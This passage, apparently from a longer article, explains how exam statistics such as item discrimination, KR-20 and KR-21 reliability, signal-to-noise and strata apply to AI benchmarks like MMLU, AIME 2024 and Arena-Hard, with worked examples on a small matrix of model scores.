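Newsom (2025) explains in a university handout that the information in a test is the sum of the information in its items, and that this sum determines how precisely the test estimates ability. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. Twenty items with a slope of 2.5 give a standard error of 0.18 for takers with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, and 0.41 for takers with a 95% chance. So a benchmark made up entirely of steep items can still measure the best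 models imprecisely if the items are too easy for them.

Birnbaum found that the items on five tests of English differed in discrimination, though not everyone accepts that items need their own slopes. A simpler model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch gives every item the same slope and lets only difficulty vary. Birnbaum checked this model against the answers of 3,805 people, using an item-total correlation adjusted for difficulty. Chance alone would have made the correlations vary with a standard deviation of less than 0.02. The actual standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.12, and even without the most extreme tenth of the items, the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67.

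If slopes differ, the percentage score is no longer the best summary of a model's marks. Birnbaum shows that under the two-parameter model, a weighted sum of the marks contains all their information about ability, with each right answer weighted by its item's slope. Models D and E both scored 1 out of 4, D on item 1 and E on item 4. If items 1 to 3 had a slope of 2 and item 4 a slope of 0.5, D's weighted sum would be 2 and E's 0.5.

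Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the model to AI in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the slope and difficulty of each item in six benchmarks, then gave each new model the items with the most information at its estimated ability. To test the method, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark that measures the same ability.

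With ten random items and ordinary percentage scores, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by their slopes and difficulties reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing items by their information reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so the choice of items and the scoring method mattered much less on long tests.

### How items add up to the spread

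The item-total correlation has an exact connection to the spread of a benchmark. It rests on the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means. The variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself. Since the total score t is the sum of the marks x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances:

variance of t = cov(x<sub>1</sub>, t) + cov(x<sub>2</sub>, t) + … + cov(x<sub>n</sub>, t)

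A covariance is also the correlation times the two standard deviations. If we write σ<sub>i</sub> for the standard deviation of item i's marks and r<sub>i</sub> for its item-total correlation, each term is σ<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>t</sub>. Dividing everything by σ<sub>t</sub> gives the standard deviation of the scores:

σ<sub>t</sub> = σ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + σ<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>

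The standard deviation of a benchmark's scores is the sum, over its items, of each item's standard deviation times its correlation with the total score. This holds without any assumptions about models' abilities or item response curves. Exam designers use the individual terms to choose questions. Myers (1964), in *Item Analysis and Test Reliability*, calls such a term the item reliability index and compares it with three other ways of picking items for a reliable test.

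The next table applies this to the small matrix.

| Item | Share of models right | Variance of marks | Covariance with total | Item-total correlation | Covariance with rest | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
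| Sum | 2.2 | 0.88 | 1.36 | | 0.48 | |

The items' covariances with the total add up to 1.36, the variance of the five scores. Each covariance is the item's own variance plus its covariance with the sum of the other items. For item 4, these are 0.24 and −0.12, so its contribution of 0.12 is positive only because item 4 is part of the total.

An item's contribution to the spread can differ from the amount the spread would fall if we deleted the item. If we delete item 4, the scores of A to E become 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their variance is still 1.36, because the item's own variance offsets the effect of its negative covariance with the other items. On the percentage scale, the standard deviation rises from 29 points to 39 because the maximum score is now three. Deleting item 3 instead would cut the variance to 0.56.

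On a longer benchmark, an item's own variance affects the spread of scores much less than its agreement with the other items does. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and each is answered correctly by half the models. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and the standard deviation is 5 points. If every pair of items has a correlation of only 0.1, the 9,900 covariances between items add another 247.5 to the variance, and the standard deviation more than triples to 16.5 points.

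Gulliksen proved in *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance* that the variance of scores on an ordinary test rises when the average correlation between items is higher and when the items are closer to each other in difficulty. Reliability, the share of that variance that comes from real differences between test takers, also rises in both cases.

### What a negative value may mean

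On a good test, stronger takers should do better on every item, so an item with a negative item-rest correlation should be checked. One possible cause is a wrong answer key. Suppose a question has four options and the key says C when the right answer is B. Strong models know the answer 90% of the time and guess otherwise, so they pick C only 2.5% of the time. Weak models know it 20% of the time and guess otherwise, so they pick C 20% of the time. The grader then marks weak models right eight times as often as strong ones.

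Verhelst recommends correlating the total score with the choice of each wrong option, which can confirm this suspicion. Those correlations should be negative, and an option that attracts the strongest takers may be the real answer. The check needs each taker's actual answers, because a table of zeros and ones does not show which wrong option a taker chose.

Ambiguity can have the same effect if strong models notice a second reading of the question that its writer missed. The item may also test a different skill. In a mathematics benchmark, models that know cricket but are mediocre at mathematics could outscore stronger models on a problem that depends on the rules of cricket. An item with this effect may still be sound. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the paper behind the OpenEval archive, lists as one possible explanation that the item measures a part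 of the intended skill that the rest of the benchmark hardly covers.

Negative values also arise by chance. For an item unrelated to the others, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1 / √(N − 1), where N is the number of models. With five models that is 0.5, so item 4's value of −0.21 is no evidence against it. With 66 models it is 0.12, so a value of −0.3 would be suspicious for a single item, though among several hundred items a few might reach that value by chance.

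There is good evidence that low discrimination often points to a faulty answer key. Hofmann and colleagues compared their selections with a separate project in which people had checked questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, for labelling errors. Random sets of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and sets chosen by information contained 0.01. Their method avoided the faulty questions without checking the answer key, because those questions had low slopes. Slopes in their model have to be positive, so a question that favours weak models gets a slope near zero.

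### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU meant to be harder and less noisy. Its developers added more wrong options to each question, chose the questions more carefully and had experts review them. The OpenEval researchers used item discrimination to see if the changes worked. They calculated item-rest correlations for 567 MMLU items from the answers of 66 models released before November 2023, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items from the answers of 72 models released after June 2024.

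A smaller share of items discriminated weakly in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. On one of the best items, an MMLU question with a correlation of 0.84, the share of models answering correctly rose with their score on the rest of the test, as exam designers hope. On two other items, with correlations near or below zero, some models that scored well on the rest of the test did worse than models that scored badly. MMLU-Pro had some poor items despite its expert review.

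Correlations depend on difficulty, so the researchers also compared items that similar shares of models got right. They left out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model had the same result, because the correlation is undefined when results do not vary.

| Share of models right | MMLU items | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
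| 20% to 40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60% to 80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% and over | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU-Pro has the higher average in every row, but the difference in the middle row is small enough to be chance, and the last row has only two MMLU items. The first row also shows that on a quarter of the MMLU items, fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly, even though blind guessing among four options would get 25% right. Some of those items probably have a wrong answer key or one very tempting wrong option.

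The average discrimination of the items in the table is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. But two thirds of the MMLU-Pro items are in the two easiest rows, where correlations tend to be higher. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of difficulties as MMLU, its average would be 0.33. More than half of the gap therefore comes from how hard the items were for the models tested, and the remaining 0.10 is a better estimate of how much the revision improved discrimination.

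Even that remainder may not be due to the questions, because no group of models took both tests. The researchers acknowledge this and call the comparison descriptive. A group of models with a wider range of ability produces higher correlations on the same items, so MMLU-Pro could look better because the newer models that took it vary more in ability.

To check how much the MMLU-Pro values depend on the particular 72 models, the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a larger pool of 122. The new discrimination values had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. Leaving out all the models of any one developer made even less difference. The ranking of items is therefore stable within that pool, but the value for a single item is less certain, with a typical standard error of 0.07. Many models also share training data or descend from one another, so 72 models may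 amount to fewer than 72 independent test takers.

### From one item to a whole benchmark

An item's discrimination is how well results on it agree with a measure outside it, the score on the rest of the test. A benchmark's spread is calculated from the benchmark's own scores alone, so a wide spread doesn't show that the benchmark discriminates well in the sense that a good item does.

The closest counterpart of spread for a single item is the variance of its marks. Items 2, 3 and 4 in the small matrix all have a variance of 0.24, but their item-rest correlations are 0.61, 0.76 and −0.21, so grading them by variance would rate item 4 as highly as item 3. The counterpart of item discrimination for a whole benchmark would be how well its scores agree with something else, such as other tests of the same ability or success at real work. Qian and colleagues come close to this in their overall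 grade, but they count agreement with other benchmarks separately from spread.

The spread of a benchmark's scores is more informative than the variance of a single item in one respect. Coin flips can give a single item the largest possible variance, but they give a 100-item benchmark a standard deviation of only 5 points. A standard deviation of 16 points on such a benchmark shows that the items depend on a common trait that some models have more of than others. That trait might be the ability the benchmark is named after, or skill at handling the question format.

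Good items do not guarantee a good benchmark either. If we replaced all four items in the small matrix with copies of item 2, each would have a perfect item-rest correlation of 1, and models A to E would score 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The standard deviation would rise from 29 to 49 percentage points, but the test would separate only six of the ten pairs of models, because A, B and C would tie, as would D and E. The original four items separate nine pairs, although the separation of A and B depends entirely on item 4.

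## Spread that comes from noise

If ten equally able models each have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly on a 100-item benchmark, their scores will still differ. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten such scores are on average 3.1 standard errors apart, so the scores will typically range from about 42% to 58%. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points and the average gap between the best and worst scores is about 5 points.

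Both rankings are due entirely to chance, but judging by raw spread favors the 100-item benchmark, which is the worse test. Qian and colleagues' Discriminability Score has the same fault because it ignores the number of items. For these ten models, it would typically be about 0.08 on the short benchmark and 0.02 on the long one.

### How much of the spread is real

Classical test theory, the older branch of exam statistics, splits every score into two parts. The true score is the average a model would get over a great many tests of the same kind. The error is the difference between that average and the score on this particular test. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up:

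observed variance = real variance + error variance

Reliability is the real share of the total:

reliability = real variance / observed variance

The ten equal models have no real variance, so the reliability of their scores is zero however far apart the scores are. *Reliability of Scores From Teacher-Made Tests* (Frisbie, 1988), a training module for schoolteachers, gives an equivalent definition of reliability as the correlation between a group's scores on two equivalent tests. Frisbie stresses that reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of the test, since the same exam can give consistent scores in one class and inconsistent scores in another.

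What counts as error depends on the decision the scores are used for. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the ratio to AI benchmarks and gives the example of ranking models by their average over six benchmarks. A model's unusually good result on one of the six counts as error, because another choice of benchmarks would change its rank. Someone who cares only about that one benchmark would count the same result as real.

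One table of scores is enough for a rough estimate of reliability. A model with a true success rate of t has an error variance of t(1 − t)/k on k items, by the same reasoning as for the standard error. The average of t(1 − t) over all the models is m(1 − m) minus the real variance, where m is the mean score. Putting this into the equations above and solving for reliability gives:

reliability = k/(k − 1) × ( 1 − m(1 − m) / (kV) )

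V is the observed variance. This formula is called Kuder–Richardson formula 21, or KR-21, after the two psychologists who published it in 1937. Lord (1955), in *Estimating Test Reliability*, derived it from randomly parallel tests, whose items are separate random draws.

Two benchmarks, one with 100 items and the other with 1,000, might both have a mean model score of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. For the shorter one, m(1 − m)/k is 0.24/100, or 24 squared percentage points, and V is 64 squared points. The formula gives 1.01 × (1 − 24/64), or about 0.63.

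| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation (points) | 8 | 8 |
| Error variance (squared points) | 23.6 | 2.3 |
| Reliability (KR-21) | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Chance that two random models keep their order on a new set of items | 72% | 91% |

The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%, so although both benchmarks have the same spread, the shorter one gets less than halfway from 50% to 100%.

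Frisbie says there is no absolute standard for reliability, but reports that experts informally agree on 0.85 as the minimum for a test whose scores alone will be used to make decisions about individuals, and 0.65 for decisions about groups. Choosing one model over another is closer to a decision about individuals. The 100-item benchmark's reliability is below both minimums.

Making a benchmark longer usually narrows its spread. If the developers of the 100-item benchmark added 900 similar items, the real standard deviation would stay at 6.4 points while the noise fell from 4.9 to 1.5. The observed standard deviation would drop from 8 points to 6.5, and reliability would rise to 0.94. Frisbie writes that longer tests are more reliable because they spread scores more widely, which is true of the number of right answers but not of the percentages that leaderboards use.

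KR-21 tends to be too low because it treats all items as equally hard. It therefore counts differences in difficulty as noise, even though a hard item lowers every model's score and does not by itself put one model ahead of another. KR-20 avoids this by replacing m(1 − m) with the variance of the marks on each item, averaged over all items. In Frisbie's example, with 15 students and ten multiple-choice items, KR-21 is 0.37 and KR-20 is 0.43. For models A to E in the small matrix, KR-21 is 0.36 and KR-20 is 0.47, so by either formula more than half the variance in their scores is noise. KR-20 needs the marks for each item, which leaderboards rarely publish, while KR-21 needs only the scores and the number of items.

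Both figures are uncertain when few models took the test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that a language model grades, points out that it has tens of thousands of marks for estimating noise but only a handful of systems for estimating the real variance. Suppose the standard deviation of 8 points comes from 11 models. A 95% interval for the standard deviation among models of that kind runs from 5.6 to 14 points. The reliability of the 100-item benchmark could then be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.89, while that of the 1,000-item benchmark would be between 0.92 and 0.99.

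### Where the noise comes from

KR-21 and the usual standard error deal with noise from the choice of items. This noise can also change the order of models. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings vary substantially across the subjects of MMLU, so a different mix of subjects might have put a different model first.

Scores can also change between runs on the same items, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The effect can be large for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because an early choice affects every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt was counted.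 The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just noise.

How much noise matters depends on how far apart the models are. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up software, reports scores for eight agents over three rounds, with averages from 12% to 36%. Based on the published scores, the variance between rounds is about 6 squared percentage points and the real variance between agents is about 54, so a single round has a reliability of 0.90, counting only run-to-run noise. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, while those in the middle swapped places.

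In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models answered the same 200 questions several times. Their average scores were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%, so the top two were less than 2 points apart, as were the bottom two. When the researchers ranked the models using one randomly chosen run per question, the order differed from the overall ranking 29.3% of the time. Because the questions stayed the same, these differences in ranking came from the models' own inconsistency.

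Training adds noise as well. Developers who train a model twice on the same text, changing only the random starting values or the order of the documents, get two models with different scores. Scores also vary within one training run. In *Signal and Noise*, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

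Prompts and scaffolds can also shift scores, and changing the scaffold can shift them by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that scores also depend on which company hosts the model. In its comparison, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, which it counted as failures. Epoch AI also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that the same model's score on tau-bench, where agents deal with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model.

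Repeating a test does not reveal every kind of error. Frisbie distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, such as a fire drill that cuts an exam short for the whole class. An error that affects everyone this way moves all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking. But an error can also be systematic for just one test taker, like a student who reads poorly and loses marks on every literature test. Similarly, a model that handles a certain prompt format badly will score low on every run and every new set of items in that format. KR-21 will count the gap as real, and only a change of prompt would reveal the error.

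When a language model grades a benchmark, the grader is another source of noise. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a benchmark with one run per item "cannot compute its own noise floor". If a model does unexpectedly well on one item with one grader, a single mark cannot show whether that was luck or would happen again.

### Repeated runs and pairs of models

The natural way to reduce run-to-run noise is to run the benchmark several times and average the scores. Researchers usually calculate the benefit by treating the runs as coin flips with a fixed chance of success, which statisticians call binomial sampling. Under this assumption, if a model's ability and a task's difficulty give it an even chance of success, five runs should all have the same result only one time in sixteen.

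Real results often vary more than this. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) fitted two statistical models to results on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The first was a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The second let the chance vary around that value and fitted markedly better. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approach substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters most when two agents are close together.

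Suppose the chances of success on such tasks still average 50%, but follow a U-shaped distribution in which most are near 0 or 1. All five runs on a task would then agree almost half the time, and together they would give only about as much information as 1.7 independent runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found distributions of this shape for 16 models that each tried 99 coding problems five times. A model tended to solve a given problem almost always or almost never. More runs would therefore soon stop helping, and the remaining uncertainty would depend on the choice of problems.

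Repeated runs help much more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's score, because both models answer the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measures how much of the noise in the gap between two models' scores comes from the choice of questions (data noise) and how much comes from repeated answers (prediction noise), for all pairs of models on many benchmarks.

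The two kinds of noise behave differently when we subtract one model's marks from another's. Let p be a model's accuracy, so that the variance of a single mark is p(1 − p). Under the U-shaped curve that Wang found to fit the data well, half of this variance comes from differences between questions and half from luck in each answer. If both models find the same questions hard, the first half cancels out in the subtraction. The luck does not cancel, because each model has its own, and two halves add up to p(1 − p). The gap between two models of similar accuracy is then only about as noisy as one model's score:

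standard error of the gap ≈ standard error of one score

If the two models had taken different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 times as large.

For two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang calculates that the gap must be at least 12 points to be statistically significant if we treat the two scores as unrelated. The threshold falls to 8 points if we compare the models problem by problem, and to between 2 and 4 points if we also average many answers to each problem. On MATH-500, the prediction noise was typically more than twice the data noise, so averaging removes most of the noise in the gap.

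The approximation underestimates the noise of models that score close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test like MMLU, and Wang measured only benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. A smaller standard error doesn't make a gap important, because with enough runs even a tiny but consistent difference becomes statistically significant.

The result also shows how far off KR-21 can be, since it treats models as if each took its own set of items. If items differ in difficulty as Wang's curve suggests, the error variance in the 100-item example is about 12 squared points, not 24. KR-20 would then put the reliability at 0.82, compared with 0.63 from KR-21. For the same reason, the best and worst of ten equal models that averaged 50% on such a benchmark would typically differ by about 11 points, rather than the 15 given at the start of this section, which assumes that every item is equally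 hard.

### A test of spread against noise

*Signal and Noise* directly tested whether a wide spread helps people make better decisions, using the case of developers who choose training data by comparing small models.

The researchers used 25 collections of text and, for each one, models of several sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how often a benchmark ranked two collections in the same order with small models as with the 1-billion-parameter models. They call the share of pairs that agree *decision accuracy*. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right.

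They defined two quantities for each benchmark:

- Signal is the gap between the best and worst small model, divided by the mean score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of a small model's score over its last five checkpoints, divided by that model's mean and averaged over the 25 models.

Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. A benchmark could have a wide spread and still mislead developers because its scores jumped around during training, or it could have steady scores that lay too close together. The ratio of signal to noise predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU had almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but the noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU. When the researchers drew scores from different late checkpoints, decision accuracy varied less on MMLU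 than on CommonsenseQA.

Dividing by the mean does little harm in the signal-to-noise ratio, unlike in the Discriminability Score, because the mean appears in both the numerator and the denominator and nearly cancels out.

The figure of 0.79 is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that fit best. In the main text the ratio explains 63% of the variance in decision accuracy, but a table in the appendix gives 57% for the same measure. The best measures differ little, though. The standard deviation divided by the mean also explains 57%, and the average gap between two models divided by the mean explains 55%. The Gini coefficient explains only 9%. By its usual definition it is exactly half of that last measure and should do equally well, so the calculation must have differed in some way.

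The researchers measured noise between checkpoints because doing so takes almost no compute, while training a large model ten times to see the effect of the starting values would take far too much. To check this shortcut, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different orders of the training text. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy across these repeated trainings.

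Checkpoints all answer the same questions, so the noise measured across them does not include variation from the choice of questions. Wang points out this gap in training curves generally. It does not affect the experiment itself, because the small and large models also answered the same questions. But a high ratio does not show that the ranking would hold on new questions.

Adding items improved the ratio up to about 1,000 items, but after that the gains on some benchmarks were small. Three hundred questions from ARC Easy gave steadier scores than 30,000 questions that a language model wrote using the AutoBencher method. Adding items averages out luck on single questions, but it cannot remove a shift that affects many answers at once, which further training might cause.

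To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the metric. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, they measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which also registers small improvements. They then used the scores of models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 10 to 31.5 and decision accuracy from 77% to 84%. The new metric improved decisions on nine out of ten benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratio matters, although the new metric also changes what the benchmark measures.

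These findings come from small models in development that differ only in their training data. The researchers also calculated the ratio for larger models, but didn't test whether it predicts good decisions there. The ratio changes a lot with size. For SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, it fell from 8.7 among models comparable to one with 1.5 billion parameters to about 2 at 32 billion. For a 500-problem mathematics test, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. A developer would therefore have to recalculate it for each model size, and a ratio from small models may not hold for finished products.

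### Thirty problems from a mathematics contest

AIME 2024 has a Discriminability Score of 0.74, the third highest of the 15 benchmarks that Qian and colleagues graded, and they describe its ability to separate models as exceptional. Its published scores, which include 10.0%, 16.7%, 23.3% and 53.3%, are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

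Two models that differ by a single problem therefore pass the 2-point threshold in the Discriminability Score. Of the 55 pairs of models, 51 count as separated, five of them by one problem, and the other four are exact ties. Qian and colleagues describe this part of the formula as reflecting statistical significance, but a fixed threshold cannot do that, because the gap that chance can produce depends on how many problems the test has.

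The same 11 models also took MATH-500, so it is a useful comparison. The last row of the table gives the Discriminability Score that 11 equally able models would typically get by luck if they all had the average chance of solving each problem.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 30 | 500 |
| Value of one problem (points) | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean score | 19% | 71% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 14.8 | 11.9 |
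| Discriminability Score | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Reliability (KR-21) | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Discriminability Score from luck alone | 0.3 | 0.02 |

AIME 2024 is far better than MATH-500 at telling models apart when measured by the Discriminability Score, but worse when measured by reliability. Luck alone would spread the scores of eleven identical models enough to put AIME 2024 above the minimum Discriminability Score of 0.2 that Qian and colleagues recommend. MATH-500 falls below that minimum even with real differences between models.

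Most of the spread on AIME 2024 is nevertheless real. A reliability of 0.79 means that about a fifth of the variance is noise, and the test is long enough to show that a model with 16 right answers is better at this contest than one with none. Models with closer scores are harder to rank. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a gap at the average score is about 7 points, so two models have to be at least five problems apart for the gap to be significant. Only 28 of the 55 pairs are that far apart. That count is rough, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against this kind of calculation on such short tests.

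First place is one of the doubtful cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 16 problems and Qwen3-32B solved 11, a difference just large enough to be significant. But Qwen3-32B scored higher on each of the other four mathematics benchmarks. The DeepSeek model may really be better at AIME problems, or it may have been lucky.

It is also unclear how much the scores would change in another run. Qian and colleagues write that they always took the model's most probable next word, but their table of settings gives a temperature of 0.7, which would make answers vary. Their 95% interval for the Discriminability Score of AIME 2024 runs from 0.54 to 1.19. If the real differences between the models stayed the same, a test of this kind would need about 290 problems, or nearly ten years of the contest at 30 problems a year, to be as reliable as MATH-500.

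## Stratifying power: how many levels a benchmark can tell apart, and where

Stratifying power is the number of levels of ability that a benchmark can tell apart beyond noise. It is easier to interpret than reliability. A reliability of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance in a benchmark's scores comes from real differences between models, but a developer with eleven models would rather know whether the benchmark can sort them into two groups or seven. Exam statisticians have several ways to count these levels, and the benchmark that separates the most levels is often not the one with the largest standard deviation.

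### From reliability to a number of levels

Users of the Rasch model start with the separation index:

G = real standard deviation / typical error

The typical error is the square root of the average error variance. G is computed from the same quantities as reliability, and G² = reliability / (1 − reliability). Because G has no upper limit, while reliability cannot exceed 1, an increase in reliability from 0.96 to 0.99 looks small but doubles G from about 5 to about 10.

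In Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, a short note from 1992, William Fisher turns G into a number of levels, or strata:

1. Neighbouring levels should lie far enough apart that the gap between them is statistically significant. For two models with the same error, that takes 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 errors, which Rasch users round up to 3.
2. If ability follows a bell curve, a range of four real standard deviations covers about 95% of the models.
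3. Noise makes the observed scores reach a little further, so the range grows by one error.

strata = (4 × real standard deviation + error) / (3 × error) = (4G + 1) / 3

The definition comes from Benjamin Wright and Geofferey Masters's 1982 book *Rating Scale Analysis*, as quoted in Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Number of Person or Item Strata*. The next table applies it to the two benchmarks from the reliability discussion, which both have a mean score of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

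| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation (points) | 8 | 8 |
| Real standard deviation (points) | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Typical error (points) | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Separation index G | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Strata | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The shorter benchmark can do little more than separate strong models from weak ones, while the longer one can distinguish seven levels. These counts use error estimates from KR-21. Wang's results suggest a smaller error variance, which would raise the counts to about 3 and 10. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, doubling the number of levels takes roughly four times as many items.

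A count of seven strata describes a bell-shaped group with the same true standard deviation as the actual one, according to *Reliability*, a page in the manual for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps. The models themselves may not occupy seven levels, since eleven language models rarely form a bell curve. Rasch users also disagree about how to treat extreme scores. Rasch Measurement Transactions recommends strata if those scores represent real levels of performance and G itself if they are probably accidents, and notes that Wright preferred G when teaching. By G, the stricter count, the 100-item benchmark has only one level.

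### Counting the pairs a benchmark separates

Other measures avoid the bell curve by counting pairs of test takers. The oldest in use is Ferguson's delta, which the psychologist George Ferguson proposed in *On the theory of test discrimination* (1949). It divides the number of differences between test takers' scores by the largest number possible:

δ = (n² − Σf²) / (n² − n²/(k + 1))

Here n is the number of test takers, k is the number of items, and f is the number of takers with a given score. Σf² is summed over all k + 1 possible scores. The numerator is twice the number of pairs of takers with different scores. The denominator is the value the numerator would have if takers were spread equally over all possible scores.

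In the small matrix of models A to E, two models scored 1 and the others scored 2, 3 and 4, so Σf² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and delta is (25 − 7) / (25 − 5) = 0.90. *Questionnaire discrimination* (Hankins, 2007) reports Ferguson's finding that a bell curve of scores gives a delta of about 0.9 and a flat distribution gives 1. If every model has the same score, delta is 0.

Delta counts every difference in score, however small. On AIME 2024, 51 of the 55 pairs of models have different scores, so delta is 102 / 117.1 = 0.87, close to the 0.94 it would reach if all 11 models had different scores. But only 28 of those pairs differ by more than chance could easily produce. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, two models almost never tie exactly, so delta is near its maximum for almost any set of models.

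*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark Arena-Hard, counts two models as different only if their scores differ by more than noise. It resamples each model's results 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for its score, then calculates the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. The paper calls this share *separability with confidence*. Arena-Hard consists of 500 demanding requests from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A language model judges each answer against that of a fixed baseline model.

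Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models (87.4%). MT-Bench, an earlier test with 160 prompts, separated 43 (22.6%). MT-Bench still ranked the models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's human voters, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A benchmark can therefore rank models well overall without separating most pairs.

Part of Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench comes from having three times as many prompts. In a fairer comparison, between two sets of 250 prompts from another collection of conversations, the set chosen by Arena-Hard's selection method separated 86.7% of model pairs and a random set separated 75.6%. Better prompts therefore help, but by less than the comparison with MT-Bench suggests. A weaker judge also lowers the share of pairs that Arena-Hard separates, from 87.4% to 81.6%.

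Whether two models count as separated depends on how strict the rule is. The table shows the gap each rule requires between two models scoring near 50% on a 500-item benchmark, where each score has a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Rule | Gap in standard errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 8.8 |
| Centres of neighbouring strata | 3 | 6.7 |
| Significant difference, models took different items | 2.77 | 6.2 |
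| Significant difference, models took the same items | 1.96 | 4.4 |

The last row uses Wang's approximation for models that answer the same questions. Arena-Hard's rule requires a gap twice as large, so it does not separate many pairs that a direct comparison would. Shares from papers that use different rules are not comparable.

A newer benchmark, *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026), uses the more sensitive kind of test. Park and Kim evaluate 42 small vision-language models on 6,238 questions from 15 existing benchmarks. They test each model in seven ways, such as whether it answers correctly, follows formatting instructions and sticks to a right answer when the user objects, and combine the results into one number, PSCORE. To decide whether two models differ, they resample the questions 2,000 times and check whether the gap between the models stays on one side of zero.

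PSCORE separated 97.0% of the 861 pairs. The individual benchmarks separated 44% to 80%, and the average of all 15 separated 88.7%. Park and Kim also report that the best and worst models are 0.653 apart on PSCORE, a range 99% wider than on that average.

An order-preserving change of scale can alter how the ranges compare, but not the share of pairs separated. If we square every score, the better of two models is still the better one, in the original data and in each redraw, so PSCORE still separates 97.0% of the pairs. Accuracy on the original questions runs from 0.418 to 0.741 and PSCORE from 0.065 to 0.719, so PSCORE's range is 2.0 times as wide. After squaring, it is only 1.4 times as wide. On a log-odds scale, where a score s becomes log(s/(1 − s)), it is 2.6 times as wide.

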